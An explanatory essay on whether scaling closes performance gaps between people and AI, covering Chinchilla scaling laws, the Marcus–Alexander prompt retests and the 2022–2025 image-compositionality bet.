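# Does Scaling Fix a Wrong Approach? How to Read Performance Gaps Between Humans and AI

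## What scaling is, and what it would mean for an approach to be wrong

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which large networks of simple numerical units learn a task from examples. It underlies nearly all the prominent AI systems of the 2020s, including the language models behind chatbots. *Scaling* means improving such a system by increasing its size, training data or computing power without changing the method. Researchers disagree about how far scaling can go, and much of the dispute concerns *performance gaps*, which are measured differences between people and a machine on the same task.

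The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes two camps. Some researchers think past progress brought real gains in understanding and reasoning, and that much more computing power, perhaps with moderate new ideas, could bring the same kind of system to roughly human level on most cognitive tasks. Others think deep learning lacks crucial components of intelligence and that scaling alone will not supply them. Much of their disagreement about the future comes from interpreting the same record of past progress differently.

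### One failure and four readings of it

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, a short story to continue. Someone pours a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell anything because of a cold, and is very thirsty. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies. Marcus cited this in his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) as evidence that the system could not reason about the most basic everyday matters. Other explanations also fit the output, and they differ on what should happen when the system is scaled up.

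| Reading of the gap | What went wrong with the juice | What to expect from scaling up |
|---|---|---|
| Too little scale | The method was right, but the network was too small or had seen too little text | The gap closes, on new questions of the same kind as well as on the old one |
| A missing part | The system had no way, for example, to check a draft answer against known facts | Growth alone helps little; the gap closes soon after someone adds the part |
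| An approach wrong in kind | Predicting words never yields a grasp of juice, poison and death | Errors persist or move: a larger model passes the published question and fails a variant |
| An unfair test | The ominous details resemble the start of a crime story, and a death is a plausible next line | Growth is beside the point; a better-worded question closes the gap at the existing size |

The unfair-test reading draws on an old distinction between *competence*, what a system knows or can do in principle, and *performance*, what it shows in a given test. A person who can add well can still get sums wrong in a noisy room. For a language model, the test conditions include the wording of the question. When the model acts over many steps, they also include the *harness*, the software that controls what the model sees, what it can remember and what tools it has. Two teams can test the same model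 in different harnesses and report quite different gaps.

A closed gap can also be misleading. The juice story has been on the web for years, so a later model may get it right because its training text included both the story and Marcus's complaint about it. This is called *contamination*, which means that the training data contains test questions or close copies of them. Contamination makes it look more as if the earlier model just lacked scale. The usual remedy is to write new questions of the same kind.

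In practice, the line between a missing part and a wrong approach is blurry, because engineers can add a lot to a system before people agree that it is a different one. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviewed 186 papers on machine learning for structured data such as tables, graphs, molecules and proteins. In several fields, developers first gave a language model everything as text, found this insufficient, and then put a structural component back in. Chemistry researchers, for instance, reattached graph-based tools after text-based models failed to track the rings and branches of molecules reliably. Rezaee, who screened the papers alone, concludes that specialisation has moved elsewhere in these systems rather than disappeared. This is evidence against language models that work only on text, but much weaker evidence against language models as a base to build on. A workable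 rule is that the system was missing a part if the trained network stays at the centre after the repair, and that the approach was wrong if developers must discard the network and train something else on a different principle.

### What can grow

*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The network processes an enormous amount of text, split into *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers, called *parameters*, to predict the next token a little better. The *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In the early 2020s, "scaling" nearly always meant more pretraining.

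Developers can also scale reinforcement learning and inference-time compute. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by rewarding good results. For language models, the rewarded tasks are mostly ones that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems and programs. The model makes an attempt, a checker scores it, and training adjusts the parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. Scaling this process means using more tasks, more attempts or more computing power. *Inference-time compute* is the computing power a finished model uses to answer, for example by writing out long reasoning or making many attempts at one question. The model works for longer, but its parameters don't change.

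So "scaling has stalled" can be true of pretraining and false of reinforcement learning in the same month. Scaling can also be hard to separate from a change in method. A developer who first adds reinforcement learning to a pretrained model is adding a new part to the method, but spending a hundred times more on it afterward is scaling. If a gap closes after both steps and nobody measured it in between, we can't tell which step closed it.

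### The scaling law

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula for how loss falls as model size, data or computing power grows. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential set for language models in 2020. The best-known successor comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the results:

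L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. No amount of growth removes it.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from training for a limited time on a limited sample of text.
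- A, B, a and b are constants that come out of the fit, as does E. The published values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

Training on ten times as much data, with nothing else changed, divides the data term by 10^0.28, or about 1.9, a cut of about 47%. Another tenfold increase cuts the remainder by 47% again, so each step takes ten times as much added data as the one before and brings about half the gain. The total loss falls far less. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a size term of 0.08, a data term of 0.16 and a total loss of 1.94. Ten times the data lowers the total to 1.86, a fall of 4%.

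Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so on a fixed computing budget, a larger model has to be trained on less text. For a budget ten times larger, Kaplan's group had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion, a little over threefold each. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same computing budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a large range of tests. It averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

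A model can therefore have too little scale without having too few parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but, by the figures in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), fewer than two training tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 had about 1,875. That is far above the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a small model is cheaper to run after training.

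The constants in the formula needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published figure and fitted the formula again. They got 0.3658 for the data exponent b. The original fit gave 0.2849, which the original paper rounded to 0.28, and the rounding alone caused visible errors. The larger problem was that the original fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. One clue was that the reported error margins were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. Another was that the original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann's group had used 20 for Chinchilla, which is about what the corrected constants give.

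With the corrected exponent, ten times the data cuts the data term by 57%. But the corrected fit also gives a model like Chinchilla a smaller data term to begin with, so its total loss falls by only about 2%. The exponent is still unsettled. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted the Chinchilla data by other procedures and obtained values of 0.44 to 0.46. Other researchers have reproduced the rule of growing model and data together, and it appears reliable. The exponents, which long extrapolations depend on, deserve less trust.

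### What a lower loss leaves open

Loss is an average over all text, and most text is easy to predict. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern's 2020 essay responding to GPT-3, describes what a model learns as its loss falls, measured in bits per character. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning words and punctuation lowers it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Gwern estimates that people reach about 0.7 bits.

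Some abilities contribute very little to this sum. For example, a sentence might say that Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Gwern estimates that a model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that picks at random by less than 0.02 bits per character. Any reader would notice the difference at once, but it barely changes the loss. A model can therefore gain an ability with almost no change in the loss curve, while a visible drop may come from something mundane, such as better recall of names.

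Gwern drew an optimistic conclusion. He argued that once a model has learned the easy regularities, its remaining errors involve causes, common sense and other people's intentions, so it can only improve further by getting better at those. But he also asked what larger models would learn, and said he did not know and knew of nobody who did. In Nautilus, Marcus drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argued that the measures that had improved with scale were measures of word prediction, not comprehension. He added that scaling laws are observations, like Moore's law about computer chips, and may stop holding.

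Pessimistic predictions have failed too. The forum post *larger language models may disappoint you* predicted that GPT-3's successors would do wonderful things but would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and would achieve little in abstract reasoning. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that language models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Reinforcement learning contributed to that result, so it was not a test of falling loss alone.

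### Scale of what?

People who disagree about scaling often mean different things by it. Advocates of scale most often quote *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI and finds that general methods that make use of computation won in the end, by a large margin. In chess, massive search won, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play won in Go. General methods also won in speech recognition and computer vision. Each time, researchers built in their own knowledge, gained from it at first, hit a plateau, and then lost to methods that relied on search and learning. Sutton attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper while researchers typically plan as if the amount available to them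 were fixed.

The essay does not mention language models, and none of this is a forecast about them. In *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, a reply to enthusiasts of scale, Marcus summed up Sutton's argument as more data, computed over more effectively. Sutton would not put it that way. Text written by people is human knowledge, and he suspects that models that depend on it will be another example of the kind of approach that loses out in the bitter lesson.

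Sutton gave his reasons in the interview with Patel. The description of language models as a "dead end" comes from the interview's headline, not from Sutton. He argued that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen. In ordinary use it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing, so it has no goal and no ground truth to learn from. Sutton called this "starting in the wrong place". Patel objected that pretraining gives a model a sensible starting point, good enough to get some answers right, and that it can then learn from reward, as it evidently does in mathematics. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because the rules are known and finding a proof resembles ordinary planning, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

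By 2026 his verdict was more mixed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the company the two men had founded, Sutton called language models a positive example of the bitter lesson because they made enormous scaling possible, and a negative one because the finite internet will eventually hold them back. His main complaint was that their parameters never change once training ends. Javed did not object to pretraining itself, but he said that the company's learning algorithms could not simply take over an existing model and that someone would have to train a new one from scratch. This suggests that adding continual learning would mean replacing existing models.

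Gwern is closer to what most people mean by a believer in scale. He distinguishes two hypotheses. The strong one is that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. The weak one, which he attributed to DeepMind, is that researchers must still find the right algorithm for each function of the brain, one at a time, and scale each of them. GPT-3 moved him towards the strong version. It was 117 times larger than its predecessor, used what he considered an obsolete design, and could pick up new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had built it to do that. Two years later, Gwern reported that performance was still improving with scale along the same trend.

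Marcus thinks neural networks are themselves the problem, at least when used without help. *Breaking news* restates a claim he dates to 1998, that networks generalise within the space of their training examples but have considerable trouble with *out-of-distribution* data, which is unlike the data they were trained on. He also stresses *compositionality*, which means building or understanding a whole from its parts and the way they are combined. For example, a system must not confuse "a red cube on top of a blue cube" with "a blue cube on top of a red cube". Symbols work well for this because a rule for x and y works for any x and y. As in his 2018 critique of deep learning, he proposes keeping the networks and adding explicit symbols, rules or programs to create a *neurosymbolic system*. As evidence he cites a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map for every game,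 in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by three to one.

Sutton and Marcus both take computer Go as support for their views. Sutton sees it as a case of search and learning outperforming human knowledge. Marcus sees DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as a hybrid, because it joined a neural network to tree search, a symbolic technique from the 1950s. Both descriptions are accurate. A success can easily fit two theories when nobody has said beforehand which components belong to which theory.

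Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning, has little sympathy for hand-built symbols and also doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. In a picture that Gwern borrows from him, most learning comes from raw data, less from labelled examples, and least from reinforcement learning. Gwern saw GPT-3 as a sign that learning from raw data was starting to work. LeCun thinks deep learning is sound but that predicting words is a poor way to learn from raw data. He wants networks that learn a *world model*, largely from video and other sensory input. Such a model predicts what will happen next and what a given action would bring about, and the system can use it to plan.

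So anyone who says "the approach is wrong" has to specify which approach they mean. If a language model kept failing at some task, that would count against Gwern's view. If a different kind of neural network with no symbols in it then succeeded, that would count against Marcus's view too, but not against LeCun's.

### The monkey and the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a more general objection decades before language models existed, which Melanie Mitchell quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Dreyfus used the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that the field has been moving along a continuum with AI at its end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

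The comparison is a good reply to anyone who offers a rising curve as proof, since the monkey's altitude would also rise steadily. But it shows only that steady progress is compatible with never arriving. The monkey's attempt is absurd because we already know that trees end and that there is nothing to climb above them. Without that knowledge, gaining height would be at least weak evidence of getting closer to the goal. Anyone who makes the objection therefore needs an independent reason to expect a barrier, and the machine's failure to get there so far is not one.

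Dreyfus did have independent reasons. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) argued that any attempt to analyse intelligent behaviour in the language of digital computers leaves out three human ways of handling information, namely fringe consciousness (roughly, using cues without attending to them), the discrimination of essence from accident, and tolerance of ambiguity. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought these general considerations mattered more to his case than the complaints about slow progress. It is doubtful whether they carry over to deep learning, because Dreyfus was writing about programs whose steps people had spelled out, whereas a network picks up whatever cues improve its predictions, including cues that nobody could state. He also left room for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as their only prototype.

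More recent critics have also proposed limits to scaling. Marcus's is the edge of the training data, and Sutton's is the finite stock of human text. Both are more useful than a general warning because they identify where scaling should stop helping. Optimists should be similarly specific. Hoffmann's formula describes loss and has no term for ability, and Gwern admitted that the case for pretraining could be sound in principle and still fail. Pretraining might require more text than exists, impossibly large models, or an entirely different architecture, or the networks might keep absorbing surface facts without learning anything deeper.

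An argument at this level of generality can run for decades, and this one has. Particular gaps are easier to settle, provided someone kept track of the answers to five questions:

1. What was the gap, and how did the testers measure it in people and in the machine?
2. Who made which diagnosis, and did they commit to it before the outcome was known?
3. What did developers or testers then change: the size, the data, the training, the time allowed for an answer, the parts, or the test?
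4. How far did the gap close, on new questions as well as on the published ones?
5. What remained, and was it the same failure or a different one?

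## Prompts that early models failed, and a bet about pictures

Marcus began listing failures like the cranberry juice story before GPT-3 existed. In January 2020 he published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. Its designers had given it no grammar and no notion of objects, time or cause. Marcus therefore treated it as a test of an old idea, often associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can start as a nearly blank slate and learn everything from experience. Marcus belongs to the opposing tradition, which holds that minds need some innate structure.

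Marcus gave GPT-2 credit for fluent prose and some good guesses. For someone who grew up in Athens, it correctly gave Greek as the person's language. It did worse with less famous places, giving Creole for someone from Mykonos and English for someone from Hamburg. It also failed to add one trophy to two. Its answers changed from run to run, and the same prompt about a man from Delphi produced Greek, Latin and Coptic Arabic. On a small benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before, its accuracy was about 20.6%. He gave no figures for people, presumably because he thought they would find the questions trivial. He concluded that the blank-slate experiment had so far failed despite enormous investment, and that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

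GPT-3 came out a few months later, and Marcus and Davis repeated the exercise in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), the MIT Technology Review article that included the juice story. OpenAI had not given them access, but someone on Twitter let them run about 150 prompts. They designed the prompts to be hard and left out any that an online game running on GPT-3 had already answered sensibly.

### The retest of 2022

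In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander gave many of the same prompts, word for word, to a newer version of GPT-3. He reported the results in *My Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten.

| Situation in the prompt | Original answer | Newer GPT-3, June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone puts one cookie on each of four plates and counts the cookies | GPT-2: "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling" | 4 |
| A dining table is too wide for the doorway | GPT-3: remove the door and cut it in half with a table saw | Remove the legs of the table |
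| A lawyer due in court has stained suit pants and a clean, stylish bathing suit | GPT-3: wear the bathing suit to court | Wear the bathing suit, and explain to the court that there was no time to change |
| Someone leaves their keys in a pub and goes home | GPT-2: the keys are "on that old genie" in a tower in England | The keys are "in my purse" |

Alexander retested nine prompts from the GPT-2 essay and six from the GPT-3 article, and graded the answers himself. He counted five to seven correct answers in the first set, depending on how strict the grading is, and 4.5 in the second, including half a point for the lawyer prompt.

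He also thought that the wording of the questions caused some of the remaining errors. GPT-3 still wrote that a person from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish. But an American who mentions to other Americans that they speak a language fluently probably doesn't mean English. When Alexander asked for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, GPT-3 answered English. When he turned the story about the keys into a plain question, GPT-3 answered that they were on the table in the bar.

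Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation of language models, then gave five of Marcus's prompts to its own workers. Of the 15 people who continued the lawyer's story, six chose the bathing suit. A third of the answers about languages didn't name the obvious one (one had someone from Mykonos speaking Dothraki, a language from *Game of Thrones*), and half of the answers about the keys didn't put them in the pub. So the unfair-test reading looks right for these prompts. People who see an unfinished story, with no hint that it is a reasoning test, try to make it interesting. This doesn't explain the cookie answer, though. Surge did not test that prompt, and it is hard to see how putting 24 cookies on four plates would make a story more interesting.

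### Specific strings and general phenomena

Alexander pointed to a pattern in which Marcus lists a model's failures as signs that it lacks real intelligence, and within a year or two a new model gets most of them right. He expected this to continue, including with DALL-E 2, the image generator that OpenAI had just announced. He guessed that DALL-E 2's successor would be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different" and would solve its problems.

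He cautioned that someone could upgrade ELIZA, a 1960s keyword-matching chatbot, to address one complaint after another, and it would still not be intelligent. The psychologist Steven Pinker went further in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples avoid the…*. He doubted that each new GPT would avoid the errors of the last. Even if it did, he wrote, that would not show that human language works like a GPT, or that GPTs were approaching general intelligence.

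Marcus replied within a day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He accepted that the chance of a correct answer to any given prompt had gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he cared whether the same general kinds of failure would recur, not whether the same prompts would cause them, and he saw no sign that the newer models had acquired a model of the world. Users had recently found that GPT-3 did better on some problems if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". Marcus gave a new example in which Davis added this phrase to a question about when a cow that died yesterday will be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow must be born, and answered nine months.

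Davis also found a flaw in the retest. Alexander had tried only prompts that the older models failed, so he could find improvement but not decline. This selection can also exaggerate improvement, because language models choose their words partly at random and may fail a prompt once and pass it the next time. If a model gets a certain kind of prompt right 40% of the time, and someone reruns it on six that it failed, it will get 2.4 right on average, and four or more in about 18% of reruns. Alexander's 4.5 out of six is therefore weak evidence. When Davis ran the full set of questions from the GPT-3 article on the newer model, he found a much smaller improvement, because it got some questions right that the older model had missed but missed others that the older model had got right. Luck explains less of the result on the nine prompts that GPT-2 failed. If GPT-2 got about a fifth of such prompts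 right, as on Marcus's benchmark, it would get about two of the nine right by chance on a rerun, and the newer model got at least five.

It is also unclear whether size was responsible. GPT-3 was so much larger than GPT-2 that scale is a natural explanation for the improvement on the first list. For the second list, Alexander compared two versions of GPT-3. He called the new one bigger, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further on examples written by people and on people's rankings of its answers. The largest InstructGPT that OpenAI described had the same 175 billion parameters as the original GPT-3. If Marcus was right about the model, the improvement on the second list came from this extra training.

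Contamination was a third possible explanation. OpenAI kept its training data secret, and Marcus passed on a suggestion that it might have added his examples. Alexander had anticipated this and tried a conceptually similar variant alongside each prompt. He concluded that nobody had added Marcus's examples by hand, but he did not publish the variants. Such a check can rule out that the model memorised an answer, but not that someone trained it on a thousand questions about plates and cookies. Still, if a model learns from those questions to answer any new one about plates, pots or parking spaces, it has learned the skill. Contamination is therefore a matter of degree, and evaluators have to measure how far a question can depart from the published prompt before the model fails.

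Neither man's standard measured that. Alexander looked at whether old failures get fixed, which could happen even if a model failed as many new questions as before. Marcus looked at whether he and Davis could still find failures. He offered to bet that they would find lots within a day of getting access to GPT-4, and Alexander declined because he expected them to. But a determined critic can find failures in any system that makes any errors. A better test would have given both the old model and the new one fresh questions written by a fixed procedure.

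In a second post, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander asked why the failures should count against scaling. GPT-2 had roughly one billion parameters, GPT-3 had roughly 100 billion, and the human brain has 100 trillion, by an estimate he called irresponsible. GPT-2, 100,000 times smaller than the brain, reasoned badly, and GPT-3, 1,000 times smaller, did noticeably better. He did not think this suggested that a brain-sized system would fail. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%. He argued that young children do not lack some module that adults have, so a middling score needn't mean that an AI lacks one.

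Marcus objected in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had never claimed proof. Systems that had received more money than almost any project in history still made these errors, and he took that as evidence for trying something else. He gave a 90% chance that general intelligence would need a paradigm shift and an 80% chance that it would need explicit symbols. Alexander gave 60% and 34%. So Alexander too thought something beyond scale would probably be necessary, although he had titled his first post *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*. Marcus said he would change his mind if a GPT-10 that was just a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives.

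### A hundred dollars on five pictures

The other half of the argument was about images, and a reader of Alexander's blog put it to a proper test. DALL-E 2 produced attractive pictures but often ignored how the parts of a prompt fitted together, a failure of compositionality. When Alexander asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it mostly included the right shapes and colours but arranged them wrongly. Alexander predicted that "a slightly better language model" would fix most such problems, perhaps after a few months of research. Vitor, a commenter, called the prediction naive. He thought the images showed that DALL-E 2 lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level intelligence.

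They bet $100 on it in June 2022. On 1 June 2025 they would give five prompts to the best image generator available and make ten images for each. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five prompts, at least one image got every detail right. Gwern, who had already taken a side in the wider dispute with his essay on the scaling hypothesis, would settle disagreements. Some image generators of the time refused to draw people, so the two men allowed robots in place of people.

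Alexander tells the rest of the story in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, on Astral Codex Ten. The table gives the score for each scene.

| Scene | DALL-E 2, June 2022 | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stained glass: a woman in a library, on her shoulder a raven with a key in its mouth | No | No | No | No | Yes |
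| Oil painting: in a factory, a man looks at a cat in a top hat | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digital art: a child crosses a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3D render: an astronaut in space holds a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Pixel art: a farmer in a cathedral holds a red basketball | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Total | 0/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 |
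| Judge | Alexander | Surge AI | Surge AI | Alexander | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

The result depended on who judged the pictures. In September 2022 Alexander gave Google's Imagen 3/5 and announced his victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He gave 2/5 to Parti, another Google system, and nothing to DALL-E 2 or the open model Stable Diffusion. His readers objected. Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, had his professional evaluators judge the Imagen pictures, and they accepted only the cat. They thought the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and the ball was more orange than red. Alexander agreed to wait. In January 2024 Chen's team accepted two of DALL-E 3's scenes, although a prediction market had put Alexander's chance of winning at 62%. By Alexander's own count, Imagen 3 reached the winning score that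 December, but he could no longer reach Chen to confirm it.

GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in June 2025, got all five scenes right on the first try, which was far better than the bet required. Under the rules, a generator that draws each scene correctly in only one image out of fifteen has about an even chance of getting any given scene right in ten attempts, and about an even chance of winning the bet. Alexander later admitted that the earlier models had been "sort of blundering about" and that the judges were right to reject them.

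Alexander was right about the outcome, though the fix took three years rather than a few months. Vitor was wrong that these scenes required human-level intelligence, since GPT-4o produced them and nobody involved thought it was that intelligent.

### What changed between DALL-E 2 and GPT-4o

DALL-E 2 handled a prompt in two steps. A network called CLIP turned the text into a list of numbers, and the rest of the system used that list to produce a picture by *diffusion*, which starts with random noise and removes it little by little. OpenAI had trained CLIP to match images with their captions. To do that, CLIP usually needed to register only that a caption mentioned, say, an astronaut, a fox and lipstick. It rarely needed to register who was wearing the lipstick, because few other captions differed only in that. Much of the sentence structure was therefore lost before the system began drawing.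 OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2 reported that the system was worse at attaching properties to the right objects than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI system that did not pass the prompt through CLIP in this way.

For Imagen, Google's researchers changed how the system processed prompts. They used T5, a language model trained on text alone, and found that enlarging it improved the images more than enlarging the network that generated them. They came closest to testing scale alone with Parti, training the same design at four sizes, from 350 million to 20 billion parameters. The larger versions followed prompts better.

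For DALL-E 3, OpenAI changed the captions in the training data. Captions on the web are often useless as descriptions. A holiday photo's caption may name the beach but not mention the dog, the red bucket or which of them is on the left. OpenAI trained a separate model to write detailed captions and used these for 95% of the training examples. It also had a language model expand each user's prompt before the image generator received it.

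With GPT-4o, OpenAI made a bigger change by building image generation into the language model itself. The model generated pictures piece by piece in sequence, much as it generates text. One of the strongest language models in the world was now interpreting the prompt. OpenAI has not published the model's size, its training data or how much each change contributed.

That leaves no direct measurement of how much of the improvement was due to scale, but there is some indirect evidence. GenEval, a widely used benchmark from 2023, has 553 short prompts about objects, colours, counts and positions. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had people judge the images that eight generators made for these prompts. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, with about two billion parameters, got 75.2% right, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with about eight billion, got 77.0%. When a language model expanded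 the prompts first, the smaller model's score rose to 85.9%, higher than the larger model's score on the original prompts. Flux.1-dev, an open model from 2024, went from 73.1% to 95.3% with the expanded prompts and no change to its parameters.

The comparison is rough because the two Stable Diffusion models differ in more than size. Still, the evidence suggests that making the image network larger helped less than giving it better instructions. Much of the improvement came from the language models that write captions and interpret prompts, which themselves improved partly through scale. In June 2022, Alexander made two guesses about what would solve the problem: a better language model, or a bigger but otherwise unchanged DALL-E. The first guess has held up well, but neither DALL-E 3 nor GPT-4o fits the second.

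### New prompts for a new model

The day after Alexander declared victory, Marcus answered with *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*. He conceded the bet and called GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2. It handled, for example, a nightclub scene in which a scientist holds a blue frisbee that has a red basketball on it. But he disputed Alexander's opening claim that the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He argued that success on five prompts that had been public for three years could not show such mastery, since developers could have trained on them or on made-up examples like them.

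Marcus then offered his own prompts. One asked for five characters on a stage, from left to right: a one-armed person, a dog with five legs, a bear with three heads, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle. GPT-4o failed it four times in a row. In the first image, the man had both arms, the bear had only two heads, and the bicycle still had a wheel. Marcus said he found half a dozen clear failures in less than an hour. He predicted that people would still find such failures easily at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs" (large language models).

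About two weeks earlier, he had tried Google's Imagen 4 for *Image generation*. He asked it for a horse riding an astronaut, an example he had used against the original Imagen in 2022 because it reverses a familiar picture. Imagen 4 failed all four times. It also failed to draw a woman writing with her left hand and wearing a watch showing 3:20 on her right. When he asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, it drew one growing out of the monkey.

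Some of these results depended on which system he used. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader gave ChatGPT altered versions of Marcus's older prompts to guard against contamination. It drew a horse riding a cowboy and correctly arranged a purple sphere and three coloured blocks, but it still got the woman with the watch badly wrong. When the reader asked for the watch as code instead of a picture, ChatGPT no longer set the hands to 10:10, though it made other mistakes, and Anthropic's Claude got the drawing more or less perfect. The reader concluded that ChatGPT had understood the original request but could not draw the time. That distinction matters for Marcus's diagnosis, even though it makes no difference to a user who wants a picture of 3:20.

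Davis, who had worked with Marcus on most of these critiques, produced the most careful comparison. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025), he repeated 17 prompts that he had first tried on DALL-E 2 in 2022 and again on ChatGPT in November 2024. He allowed three attempts at each prompt and explained what was wrong after each failure. ChatGPT had failed 11 of the prompts, and GPT-4o failed four in July 2025. Davis wrote that even GPT-4o's wrong images were mostly a lot closer to what he had asked for. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears and a violin without a bridge, but it could not replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's, and it left the chain broken when he asked for a bicycle without wheels.

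Contamination alone can't easily explain this improvement. The prompts had been public since 2022, so they could have reached the training data well before November 2024, when ChatGPT failed most of them. The image generator had changed in the eight months since. Several of the remaining errors involve how a bicycle works, including one on an extra prompt that asked for a bicycle with both pedals visible. Many people also get this wrong when they try to draw a bicycle from memory.

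### Image generators in 2026

By the end of 2025 the basic version of the gap had closed. Kamath and colleagues had human judges score images made from the GenEval prompts. Stable Diffusion 2.1, from 2022, got 42.5% right, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, from 2025, got 96.7% with expanded prompts. The benchmark's automatic scoring had hidden this because it relied on older vision software that failed to recognise objects in the newer images. On the unexpanded prompts, it gave the Gemini model 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. Developers still publish the automatic scores. *Nucleus-Image* (2026), for example, lists GPT Image 1, GPT-4o's image generator, at 84% overall but only 61% for giving two objects the right colours. Scoring errors may account for some of that shortfall.

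Kamath and colleagues therefore wrote a harder benchmark of 800 prompts, each combining three to ten parts, which can be objects, properties, numbers or relations. One of the longest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. The best of the eight generators got every part right for 35.8% of the prompts that people judged. A generator can score this low while getting most parts right, because one wrong part fails the whole prompt. If each part independently has an 85% chance of being right, a model will get about 61% of three-part prompts and 20% of ten-part prompts completely right, and the average across lengths from three to ten parts is 37%.

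So a low score on long prompts shows that a model cannot combine parts only if the score is lower than its errors on single parts predict. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh argue in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* that scores do fall this far. In their survey, models that handle negation, counting or spatial relations one at a time fail badly when a prompt combines them. They give three causes: training captions almost never mention what is absent from a picture, evaluations reward images that merely look plausible, and attention, the mechanism that relates words and image regions to one another, is unsuited to discrete logic. Better data and better tests could fix the first two, so only the third would mean that the approach itself is wrong.

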